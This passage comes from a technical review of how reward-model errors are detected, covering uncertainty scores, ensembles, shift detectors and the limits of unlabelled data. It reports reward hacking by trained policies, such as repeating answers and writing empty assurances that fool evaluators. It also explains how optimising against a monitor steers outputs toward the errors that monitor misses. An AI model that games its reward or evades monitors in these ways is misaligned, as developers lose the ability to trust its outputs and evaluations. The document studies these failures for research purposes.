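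The confidence helps to rank the pairs but is poorly calibrated. A log-probability difference of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so a calibrated model would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 of the pairs above the threshold. The actual error rate was 3 in 100 on RewardBench and 23 in 100 on JudgeBench.

In one confident error, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One response refuses and suggests renovation, while the other explains how to check for asbestos and obtain permits. The model preferred the refusal with a confidence of 5.62, or about 99.6%, and chose it again when the researchers made it reason in writing. Forced reasoning corrected only 10 of the 61 confident errors on RewardBench and 8 of the 48 on JudgeBench, but 385 of the 877 on RM-Bench. The same model therefore also has trouble correcting many of the errors that the margin misses.

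The benefit of selective reasoning varied in the same way. Based on accuracies in the study's main comparison, reasoning on 33% of RewardBench pairs gave 83% of the gain from reasoning on all of them, and reasoning on 41% of RM-Bench pairs gave 76%. On JudgeBench, reasoning on 66% of pairs gave only 61% of the gain, no better than choosing pairs at random would be expected to give. The JudgeBench result is rough because the benchmark has only about 620 pairs.

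On RM-Bench, the margin's AUROC of 0.67 is slightly above the 0.64 implied by the results of Xu and colleagues. But the two reward models differ in size, training data and accuracy, so they make different errors, and the higher AUROC doesn't show that the margin is the better score. A fair test would compute both scores for the same reward model.

### Counting confident mistakes

*RewardUQ* compares several uncertainty methods under common conditions, although each method still trains its own reward model. A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals around the two scores don't overlap. For responses A and B, this means

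|r(A) − r(B)| > β(u(A) + u(B)),

where u is the uncertainty of a score and β sets the width of the intervals. The prediction is also right or wrong according to the reference label, which gives four counts. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 48 | 32 |
| **Wrong** | 4 | 16 |

A monitor that flags unconfident predictions would catch 16 of the 20 errors (80%) and raise 32 false alarms, flagging 40% of the pairs the model got right. The difference between the two rates is 0.4, so the AUROC for errors is 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7.

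To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines the counts into one number:

RS = CR / (R + αW) − CW / (W + αR).

R and W are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, CR and CW are the numbers of confident right and confident wrong predictions, and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0, the ranking score equals the 0.4 in the example. The study sets α to 0.2 so that accuracy also counts.

This choice makes the ranking score hard to interpret as a measure of error prediction. With α at 0.2, the example scores 0.46. A reward model that is right on 90 of 100 pairs and confident about all of them scores 0.62, although its confidence can't identify any of its errors. The ranking score may suit a developer who wants one number for a reward model's overall usefulness, but comparing the four counts directly is better for choosing a monitor.

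The experiments used reward models trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. The methods were ensembles of small output layers, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned networks, random dropout, and a Laplace method with a linear output layer. The Laplace method ranked highest in most settings, but below the ensemble of output layers after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs.

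The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Laplace method and the ensemble of output layers keep the language model fixed, so they depend on the features it already has. Both did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general Qwen language model. With Qwen, they did worse than the methods that fine-tune the network. The Skywork models also raised accuracy and the number of confident correct predictions, so better error prediction alone doesn't explain the higher ranking scores.

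Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, the number of confident correct predictions rose faster than the number of confident wrong ones fell. A developer who moves to a larger reward model may therefore see fewer errors overall, but with a larger share of them confident. Average calibration did little to reveal this, since expected calibration error mostly stayed below 0.1.

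*RewardUQ* doesn't test the margin on its own, so its results don't show how much the estimated uncertainties add. The definition of a confident prediction includes the margin, so the flag would be somewhat informative even if u were the same for every prediction.

### Errors in predicted ratings

Some datasets contain a rating for each response instead of a preference between two. Training on ratings fixes the level of the scores, which makes the spread of an individual score easier to interpret. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) used HelpSteer2's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence to train a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each rating. They also trained three such models with different random seeds and used the largest difference between the models' scores to measure epistemic uncertainty.

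Lou and colleagues report that predictions with lower uncertainty are far more reliable. Predicting a variance changed accuracy only slightly. Among versions built from a Skywork reward model, the one that fitted the variance by maximum likelihood was right on 91.7% of RewardBench, compared with 92.0% for one without variances and 92.9% for one trained by regression on sampled scores.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model predicts many quantiles of the rating, such as the value that 10% of ratings should fall below. They then use held-out responses to choose how many gaps between neighbouring quantiles an interval must include to cover at least 90% of the true ratings, a technique called conformal prediction. The detector score is the width of the interval.

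The method was tested on responses rated for helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) and severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF). For each method, the error of the predicted ratings was measured on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. The baseline without an uncertainty estimate used a random half.

| Dataset | Mean squared error, random half | Mean squared error, narrowest intervals | R², random half | R², narrowest intervals |
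|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.383 | 0.563 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.013 | 0.850 | 0.985 |

R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions explain. The interval method performed best among more than a dozen methods, including dropout and ensembles.

The errors are much smaller in the selected halves, but selection by uncertainty explains only part of the difference. The two columns come from different reward models, and one may predict ratings better. Pan and colleagues don't report the interval method's error on a random half of its own predictions, which would separate the effect of selection from that of the model. The ratings of the selected responses also vary less, which makes them easier to predict. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the ratings, which is about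 3.4 in the random half of UltraFeedback and 1.9 in the selected half. With R² unchanged, the lower variance alone would have reduced the error from 1.48 to about 0.81.

Accurate ratings don't guarantee correct preferences. A model that rates two responses 3.1 and 3.0 when their true ratings are 3.0 and 3.1 is off by only 0.1 on each, but it ranks them in the wrong order. If it rates two responses 5 and 2 when their true ratings are 4 and 3, it is off by 1 on each but still ranks them correctly.

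The conformal method also guarantees only that its intervals will cover the true rating often enough on average, and only if new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which in practice means that they come from the same distribution. Pan and colleagues drew the held-out responses from the training data and acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

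### Within one dataset and across datasets

The correlations and AUROCs so far mostly compare pairs within one dataset. A deployed monitor would also have to compare pairs from different sources, where the relation between uncertainty and error can reverse.

The model that Xu and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 assigns higher average uncertainty to RewardBench pairs than to HelpSteer2 pairs, as a shift detector should. Yet it is right on 87.3% of RewardBench pairs and only 79.3% of HelpSteer2 validation pairs. By the earlier formula, a monitor that perfectly separated an even mix of the two sets would have an AUROC of about 0.43 for detecting errors. The model is right only 68.0% of the time on RM-Bench, and the same formula gives 0.57 for an even mix of HelpSteer2 and RM-Bench.

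The small validation set probably can't explain the reversal. With 352 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.2 points, and the gap is 8 points. Xu and colleagues also chose the learning rate that did best on those pairs, which would tend to inflate the validation accuracy.

Label noise is a more plausible explanation. *Diverging Preferences* found that HelpSteer2 annotators often disagree. If the model picked the truly better response in 87.3% of the validation pairs, but 11% of the labels were wrong at random, the measured accuracy would be 0.873 × 0.89 + 0.127 × 0.11, or about 79%. That level of noise is believable, although nobody has measured it for these 352 pairs.

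The difficulty of a pair probably contributes too. RewardBench includes many pairs with a clear difference in quality, and the model was right on 95.8% of the benchmark's ordinary chat pairs but only 73.8% of the harder ones. Distance from the training data doesn't measure how difficult a pair is or how noisy its label is.

The margin did better across datasets in the CAMEL results, where accuracy and the share of pairs above the threshold were both highest on RewardBench and lowest on JudgeBench. But the model was wrong on 22.9% of the JudgeBench pairs above the threshold, and on only 19.0% of the RewardBench pairs below it. A developer who used RewardBench to choose a threshold with a 3% error rate among the pairs above it would get more than seven times that rate on JudgeBench.

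Some studies treat higher uncertainty on unfamiliar data as a success in itself. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a normal distribution for each response's score. They measured a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its distribution and those of other responses. This uncertainty was low on ordinary chat and higher on datasets of mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, while an ensemble of five reward models gave much the same uncertainty on all of them.

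Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the uncertainty was higher on pairs that the reward model got wrong. Their accuracy figures give a reason to doubt that it was. The model was right on 96.3% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which include mathematics, but on only 50.2% of its harder chat pairs. If unfamiliar subject matter raised the uncertainty on the reasoning pairs, it would mostly flag pairs that the model got right. This comparison is only suggestive, because the uncertainty test used different mathematics questions.

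In another test, they reversed some of the preference labels before training. Uncertainty rose until about half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the model learned the reversed preferences. A measure of inconsistency in the training labels should behave this way. But a monitor that used this uncertainty to predict errors, judged by the original labels, would give the least warning when nearly every preference was wrong.

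The table separates the two kinds of evidence and includes the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues for comparison. The AUROCs for errors were calculated above.

| Study | Detector score | What the study tried to detect | Within one dataset | Across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble variance | Gap from an oracle's probabilities | Weak: rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 | No comparison |
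| Xu and colleagues | Distance-aware uncertainty | Reward model errors | Modest: AUROC of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench | Reversed between HelpSteer2 and RewardBench |
| Zhu and colleagues (CAMEL) | Margin, at one threshold | Reward model errors | Modest: AUROC of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.60 on three benchmarks | Right order of benchmarks, but error rates above the threshold from 3.0% to 22.9% |
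| *RewardUQ* | Overlap of score intervals | Reward model errors, combined with accuracy | Varies with the starting model and training data; no best method | No comparison |
| Pan and colleagues | Width of calibrated intervals | Errors in predicted ratings | Mean squared error 37% to 92% below a random half, partly because of a different model | No comparison |
| Sun and colleagues | Overlap of score distributions | Reversed labels and unfamiliar data | Highest when about half the training labels are reversed | Higher on unfamiliar data; no test on errors |
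| LeVine and colleagues | Energy score | Translated text | No test on errors | AUROC for shift of up to 0.77; no test on errors |

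## What changes when a policy is trained against the reward model

The error rates and AUROCs so far come from fixed collections of response pairs, which nobody selected for high reward model scores. A developer who keeps the top-scoring response, or trains a policy to score higher, favours responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's score rises but the quality of its responses does not. A detector that finds errors in a fixed collection may miss the errors that such a policy exploits.

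### Choosing high scores also chooses errors

Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a random pair, this reward model gives the better response the higher score 75% of the time, which is similar to many real reward models. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score above the mean is error. Among 16 sampled responses, the top score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

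| Responses sampled | Top score | Quality of that response | Error of that response | Quality if one response in 1,000 contains an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With normal errors, quality keeps rising as the developer samples more responses, although the score rises twice as much. In practice, performance often rises and then falls. Normal errors don't produce that fall, but rare, large errors can. The last column shows what happens if one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its quality. A developer who samples 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one with the phrase, and will almost always select it if one appears.

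A fixed test set would hardly reveal the phrase. A thousand random pairs contain about two responses with it, which raises the expected errors from 250 to about 250.5. The margin would also seem to be a good error detector, because on ordinary pairs the reward model is right 69% of the time at a margin of 1 and 93% at a margin of 3. But when only one response has the phrase, the margin averages 10 and the model is right half the time. If training makes the phrase common, a monitor that flags small margins will miss the pairs that need review.

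*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a limit on this selection effect. If a developer picks the top-scoring of K responses, the expected error in that response's score is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here v describes the spread of the errors, and for normal errors it is their variance. The limit grows slowly, rising by only 41% when K goes from 16 to 256. But it applies only if large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. The phrase in the example breaks that condition if v is just the variance of the errors, and a developer who has estimated only the variance wouldn't know.

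### Shared and individual error

Averaging several reward models removes part of the error. Write model j's error as c + u_j, where c is an error that all the models share and u_j is that model's own. If these parts are independent and the J models are equally noisy, Afrin and Shihab's formulas give

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

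Disagreement here is the mean squared distance of the models' scores from their average, after the scores are put on a common scale and their offsets are removed. The shared error c appears only in the first formula. The table applies both formulas to five models, each with a total error variance of 1, and keeps the variance of quality at 1.

| Variance of shared error | Variance of individual error | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Share of a selected response's excess score that is error |
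|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The five models that disagree most give the most reliable average, while the five that agree perfectly are no better than one model. In the middle row, adding more models of the same kind, however many, would only lower the share of error from 38% to 33%.

In this normal model, disagreement can't show which responses a given ensemble misjudges, because the disagreement on a response is statistically independent of the error in the ensemble's average. Disagreement helps only if errors are larger on some responses than on others and the models disagree more where their average is further off. That often holds to some degree, which fits the weak but positive correlation Gleave and Irving found.

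Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the models' scores can recover the shared error. Suppose all five models give the numbered list 3 extra points on the margarine question. The list may be worth 3 points more, or it may be worth nothing more and all five models overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence.

Researchers often get that evidence from a stronger model, whose own errors then distort the measurement. If its errors are independent of the ensemble's and have a variance of 0.3, the measured shared variance in the middle row rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the disagreement stays at 0.4. Researchers can correct for this by using two outside models whose errors are independent of each other. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school mathematics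 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality there.

### Hacked responses as outliers

One explanation of reward hacking is that the policy drifts toward responses unlike those the reward model was trained to compare. If so, a shift detector should predict reward model errors during policy training, even if it predicts them poorly on fixed pairs of responses.

Bayesian reward models treat their weights as uncertain and give a response a more uncertain score the further it lies from the training data. In *Bayesian reward models for LLM alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied a Laplace method to small sets of weights added to a language model. They report that using the resulting uncertainty estimates reduced reward hacking in best-of-N sampling.

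Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on a policy's ordinary responses. The network's prediction error should be low on typical responses and high on odd ones, so they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The table gives accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter policy generates up to 512 answers per problem and each method picks one. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

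| Test | Reward alone, best number of answers | Reward alone, 512 answers | Reward minus penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy on GSM8K and part of it on the other two tests, so many of the overrated answers must have been atypical. But ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer (last column) did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. Typical answers may simply be correct more often, and this reward model seems to have added little.

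*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence for the outlier account. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of typically 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts the preference label and discard other information about the text, which should remove features such as length.

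To detect reward hacking, the monitor represents each response as a list of numbers and measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new response's list and the mean list for the starting policy's responses. If the lists are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The monitor flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. At that threshold, it should flag about 1% of the starting policy's responses, and a rising share of flagged responses during training is the warning sign.

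GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked if they repeated themselves severely, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the plots show hacked responses far from the starting distribution and most other responses close to it. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Using this signal to decide when to stop training gave better policies than training to the end with an ordinary reward model.

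This is good evidence that the monitor detects a policy's collapse into repetition, refusal or irrelevance. It is weaker evidence that the monitor detects reward model errors in general, because the three criteria pick out responses that look odd, which a measure of oddness should find. A fluent health answer with a false claim meets none of the criteria, so GPT-4 would label it normal even if the reward model had overrated it, and the comparison would not penalize a monitor for missing it.

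The monitor also measures distance from the policy's early responses, not from the reward model's training data. Miao and colleagues assume that the two are close, which is common in practice, but they trained the starting policy on ShareGPT conversations and the reward model on preference data from Anthropic. The monitor would also flag a policy that moved away from its early responses and towards the reward model's training data.

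The result may not carry over to other reward models either. When Miao and colleagues plotted the internal features of an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that their monitor applies only to InfoRM's compressed features. A developer with an ordinary reward model would have to train an InfoRM model to use the monitor.

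### Flaws that the evaluators share

The other explanation is that the policy exploits flaws the reward model already had on familiar inputs, such as the tendency to score lists highly, which Eisenstein and colleagues found even in ensembles of reward models.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tests whether using several evaluators prevents a policy from exploiting its reward. The evaluators are general language models, and the reward is the log-probability that they answer "yes" when asked whether a solution is correct. A 4-billion-parameter policy, acting as its own evaluator, rose from about 30% to over 90% accuracy on GSM8K. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

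Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the policy itself and three frozen models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy learned to produce empty phrases that most of the evaluators judged favourably. Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

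Afrin and Shihab measured how independent evaluators are of one another. In one test, the average of four reward models had about as much error variance as the average of 1.5 independent ones would have. In another, they used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model to each of 120 mathematics problems. Compared with the average single evaluator, the five together raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced the overstatement of quality. They still chose a correct answer on only 10% of problems, and passed over an available correct answer on another 26.7%.

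Both explanations can be true of the same response. A solution made of repeated answers and empty assurances is unusual, and most of the evaluators also overrated it. Disagreement among the evaluators may have been a weak warning, while measuring the solution's distance from normal solutions might have worked. The explanations' predictions differ only when the exploited flaw appears in ordinary-looking text, where measuring distance would also fail.

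### Closer to the training data, and hacked more

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the outlier account. They first trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs, with a weak, medium or strong penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained each copy against the average score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the periods in which the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy.

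| Penalty in the first stage | Distance from the reward model's training data | Disagreement among the reward models | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.31) | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Medium (1.00) | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| Strong (2.38) | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy closest to the training data suffered the most damage. But disagreement among the reward models rose with the damage, so the result does not support the idea that they shared the exploited errors.

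All of these results come from three training conditions. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation and call it statistically significant, but three conditions fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The distances differ by only 0.012, and they are for responses from before the second stage, so they don't show where the hacked responses lay. The second-stage penalty also varied in strength between conditions, which could also explain the result. The reward lagged accuracy for most of the training, and the damage measure counts only the exceptions. This evidence is too weak to reject the outlier account, but it is a reason to test it with more conditions.

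### Penalties on uncertain responses

If a monitor can estimate the uncertainty u of each reward model score r, a developer can train the policy on r − λu instead of r, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then gains little from a high score if its uncertainty is also high.

The method needs the reward model's error to be small wherever u is small. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes a relationship of this kind, in which the expected size of the error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Singha combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among simulated annotators, and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The experiments did not involve language models. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that errors are small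 where uncertainty is low, because an increasing function can be large even at zero uncertainty.

A stricter version gives a useful guarantee. Suppose the error of every score is at most λu in either direction. Let g be the best available response and s the one with the highest penalised score. Then

quality(s) ≥ r(s) − λu(s) ≥ r(g) − λu(g) ≥ quality(g) − 2λu(g).

The first and last steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step holds because s has the highest penalised score. The developer therefore loses at most twice the best response's penalty, however many bad responses the policy tries. This loss is small if the best response is familiar, but the guarantee allows a large loss if it is unfamiliar, as the second pair in this invented example shows (with λ = 1).

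| Response | Quality | Score | Uncertainty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long health answer with a false claim | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Short, correct health answer | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Excellent contract clause in an unusual form | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Adequate standard clause | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The false health answer breaks the assumption because it has an error of 4 and an uncertainty of only 0.2, and the penalty leaves the wrong choice in place. The contract clauses satisfy the assumption and their scores are exactly right, but the penalty makes the developer choose the worse clause.

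The assumption is most plausible when errors come from scarce data and the models that estimate u fill the gaps in different ways. It fails for errors that all the models share and for mistakes that annotators made consistently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* avoids these cases by assuming that each score has an independent, zero-mean error. In its simulation with three possible responses, training on the scores alone made the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time, and accounting for the known variances reduced this to 0.15%. The paper acknowledges that the cautious policy may get less reward when the scores were already accurate.

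Developers can choose how broadly a penalty applies. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected responses close to the starting policy, for blocking better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their penalty applies to each response separately, so a high enough reward can outweigh it. Miao and colleagues similarly argue for penalising distance in InfoRM's features instead of changes in each word's probability. With one Llama model, InfoRM with their penalty won 39% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 16% on harmlessness prompts, where some hacking had remained. On helpfulness prompts, where they saw no clear hacking left to prevent, it won 28% and lost 24%.

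Penalties based on ensemble disagreement have a weaker record. In Afrin and Shihab's test with five evaluators, selecting by the penalised score gave a correct answer on 10.8% of problems and selecting by the plain average on 10.0%, a difference chance could easily explain. An uncertainty penalty also brought no visible benefit in Miao and colleagues' comparisons on helpfulness prompts. Across four language models, InfoRM's wins exceeded its losses by 34, 20, 13 and 16 percentage points against plain averaging, and by 33, 30, 25 and 17 points against an ensemble with the penalty.

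Selection may partly explain why a monitor can miss more errors once a policy is trained against it. Training on r − λu, where r is the reward model's score and u is the monitor's uncertainty estimate, favors responses with a high score and low uncertainty. These include the errors that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the serious errors on a fixed set of responses. Training pushes the policy away from those errors and towards the remaining 20%, so the monitor could catch far fewer than 80% of the serious errors in the policy's later responses. A developer can measure the new rate only by checking some of those responses against reference labels.

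## What can be known about errors without new labels

Reference labels cost money and take up experts' time, so developers would like to learn about errors from the old labels, reward model and stream of unlabelled inputs they already have. How much they can learn depends on what they assume about the new inputs. Without any assumptions, they can't tell whether the reward model is right outside the support, the region that the training data covers.

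### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a company trained its reward model on everyday chat and now uses it to score contract clauses under German law. One request has two candidate clauses. The first relies on a certain statute, and the second avoids it. The second clause is better if the German parliament repealed the statute last month, and the first is better if the statute is still in force.

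1. No training pair concerns the statute, so annotators give the same labels in both worlds.
2. With the same labels, base model and random seed, training produces the same reward model.
3. The margin, the feature distances, the ensemble disagreement and any other detector score computed from these ingredients are therefore the same too.
4. The reward model prefers the same clause in both worlds, so it is wrong in exactly one of them.
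5. A monitor that flags the pair raises a false alarm in one world, and a monitor that accepts it misses an error in the other.

The same reasoning applies to any two possible true reward functions that agree wherever there are labels and differ elsewhere. No score computed from the inputs and the model alone can guarantee that the reward model is right outside the support of the labeled data.

Suppose the second true reward function reverses every preference outside the support. A reward model that is wrong on 10% of the pairs there in the first world is wrong on 90% in the second. An estimate of its error rate based on the data is the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them. A detector score with an AUROC for errors of 0.8 in the first world has an AUROC of 0.2 in the second, because the reward model's errors and correct answers swap. Any score's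 AUROC therefore averages 0.5, or chance, over the two worlds.

The base language model was trained on far more than preference labels, and may well have learned which German statutes are in force. But the argument still applies to anything that neither the labels nor the pretraining text settles, such as the repeal of a statute last month.

A better objection is that the two worlds are rarely equally plausible. Few people would expect every preference to reverse when the topic changes from chat to code, and a developer can reasonably assume that this won't happen. That assumption is consistent with the argument, which shows only that the developer's confidence has to come from the assumption, since the detector score is the same whether the assumption is right or wrong.

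### The formal results

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for classifiers. Suppose a developer knows the training distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, as well as the distribution of new inputs. Without assumptions about the classifier, the developer can determine its accuracy on the new inputs only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, fixes the probability of each label for each new input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

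The same change in unlabelled data can accompany either a rise or a fall in a classifier's error rate, as an invented medical example shows. Half of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 80% of them cough, compared with 10% of the healthy patients. A classifier that diagnoses an infection whenever a patient coughs is wrong 15% of the time. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 45% to 73%. If this is because an epidemic has raised the share of infected patients to 90%, the error rate is now 19%. If it is because new evening hours attract more people with coughs, and infection is as common as before both among patients who cough and among those who don't, the error rate has fallen to 13%.

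Older theorems concern the related problem of learning a good classifier for new inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some available classifier does well on both, and the correct label for any given input stays the same (covariate shift). It proves that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee a good classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even with covariate shift and similar inputs, the learned classifier's error can exceed one half with high probability.

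Two sets of inputs are "similar" here if the classifiers under consideration can't distinguish them. For example, the labelled inputs could be the even-numbered points on a fine grid and the new inputs the odd-numbered ones. No simple rule separates the two sets, and covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both sets with different labels. Yet every odd-numbered point could have the opposite label from its neighbours.

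Some training methods adjust a network's features until a second classifier can no longer distinguish old inputs from new ones. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that making two input distributions look alike can't supply missing labels. A developer who trained a reward model this way could reduce a shift detector's AUROC to 0.5 without correcting any errors.

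These theorems describe worst cases, and real tasks are usually easier. But *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data is useful when the assumptions hold.

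### Familiar inputs with the wrong labels

The two-worlds argument also applies inside the support if annotators share a mistake. Suppose most of them believe a popular health claim that is true in one world and false in the other. Their labels, the reward model, and the detector scores are then the same in both worlds.

Held-out labels are enough to measure a reward model's error rate on familiar inputs if the reference is the annotators' own majority label, but they give only a range if the reference is an answer key. Suppose a reward model disagrees with the annotators on 20% of held-out pairs, and the annotators contradict the answer key on 10%. With two responses per pair, the reward model is wrong by the key when it disagrees with the annotators or the annotators contradict the key, but not when both happen. Its error rate could be as low as 10%, if it disagrees with every mistaken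 label, or as high as 30%, if it reproduces all the mistakes. Mistakes that annotators make consistently push the rate towards 30%, because the reward model learned from the same people.

### Reweighting known errors

Some assumptions are strong enough to make new labels unnecessary. Suppose that the correct preference for any given pair stays the same and that the labelled data covers every kind of input that now arrives. The developer can then estimate the new error rate by reweighting known errors, a technique called importance weighting:

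new error rate = average over labelled pairs of w(x) · [1 if the reward model is wrong about x, otherwise 0], with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x).

For example, suppose a reward model is wrong on 10% of held-out chat pairs and 30% of held-out code pairs. The training mix was 80% chat and 20% code, which gives an error rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. If users now send equal amounts of each, every chat pair gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every code pair a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Without any new labels, the developer can predict an error rate of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

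The estimate is less precise than one from newly labelled data because it depends heavily on relatively few code pairs. With 800 labelled chat pairs and 200 labelled code pairs, its standard error is about 1.7 points. A random sample of 1,000 newly labelled pairs would give a standard error of about 1.3 points.

The loss of precision becomes extreme when the weights apply to whole responses instead of two broad categories. Ackermann and colleagues used importance weighting to retrain a reward model as the policy changed. Each pair's weight was the probability of its two responses under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Language models give every possible response some positive probability, so in principle the old policy could have produced any response the new one does, but in practice the weights can become enormous. If each word in a pair of 100-word responses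 becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 190 million into about 1.02. In one summarization experiment, the method still raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 59.6% with standard training to 71.7% after three rounds, as judged by a larger reward model. But most of that gain may come from another part of the method, which changes which earlier policy the new one must stay close to. That change alone raised the win rate to 67.5%. With weights this close to equal, the experiment is weak evidence that reweighting can correct for a large change in policy.

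### Where reweighting fails

An input type with no labels has p_train(x) = 0, so computing its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 10% of new inputs are contract clauses, which the labelled data lacks, and the other 90%, split evenly between chat and code, have a 20% error rate. Chat and code then contribute 0.9 × 20% = 18 points to the overall error rate. The clauses contribute anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 18% and 28%, a range as wide as the clauses' share of inputs.

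*ODD* (2025) tries to narrow the range of possible error for a classifier by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. If the critic still disagrees little on the new inputs, the original is probably not too far wrong. The two goals conflict where old and new inputs overlap, so the method gives less weight to disagreement there. The resulting bound still requires the assumption that the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the critic's labels.

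Reweighting also fails when the standard of quality changes. Suppose the mix is half chat and half code, as predicted, but the new users prefer shorter answers and reverse the old preference on 30% of chat pairs. If these reversals are unrelated to the reward model's existing errors, the error rate on chat rises from 10% to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. The overall rate is then 32%, while the reweighted estimate stays at 20%.

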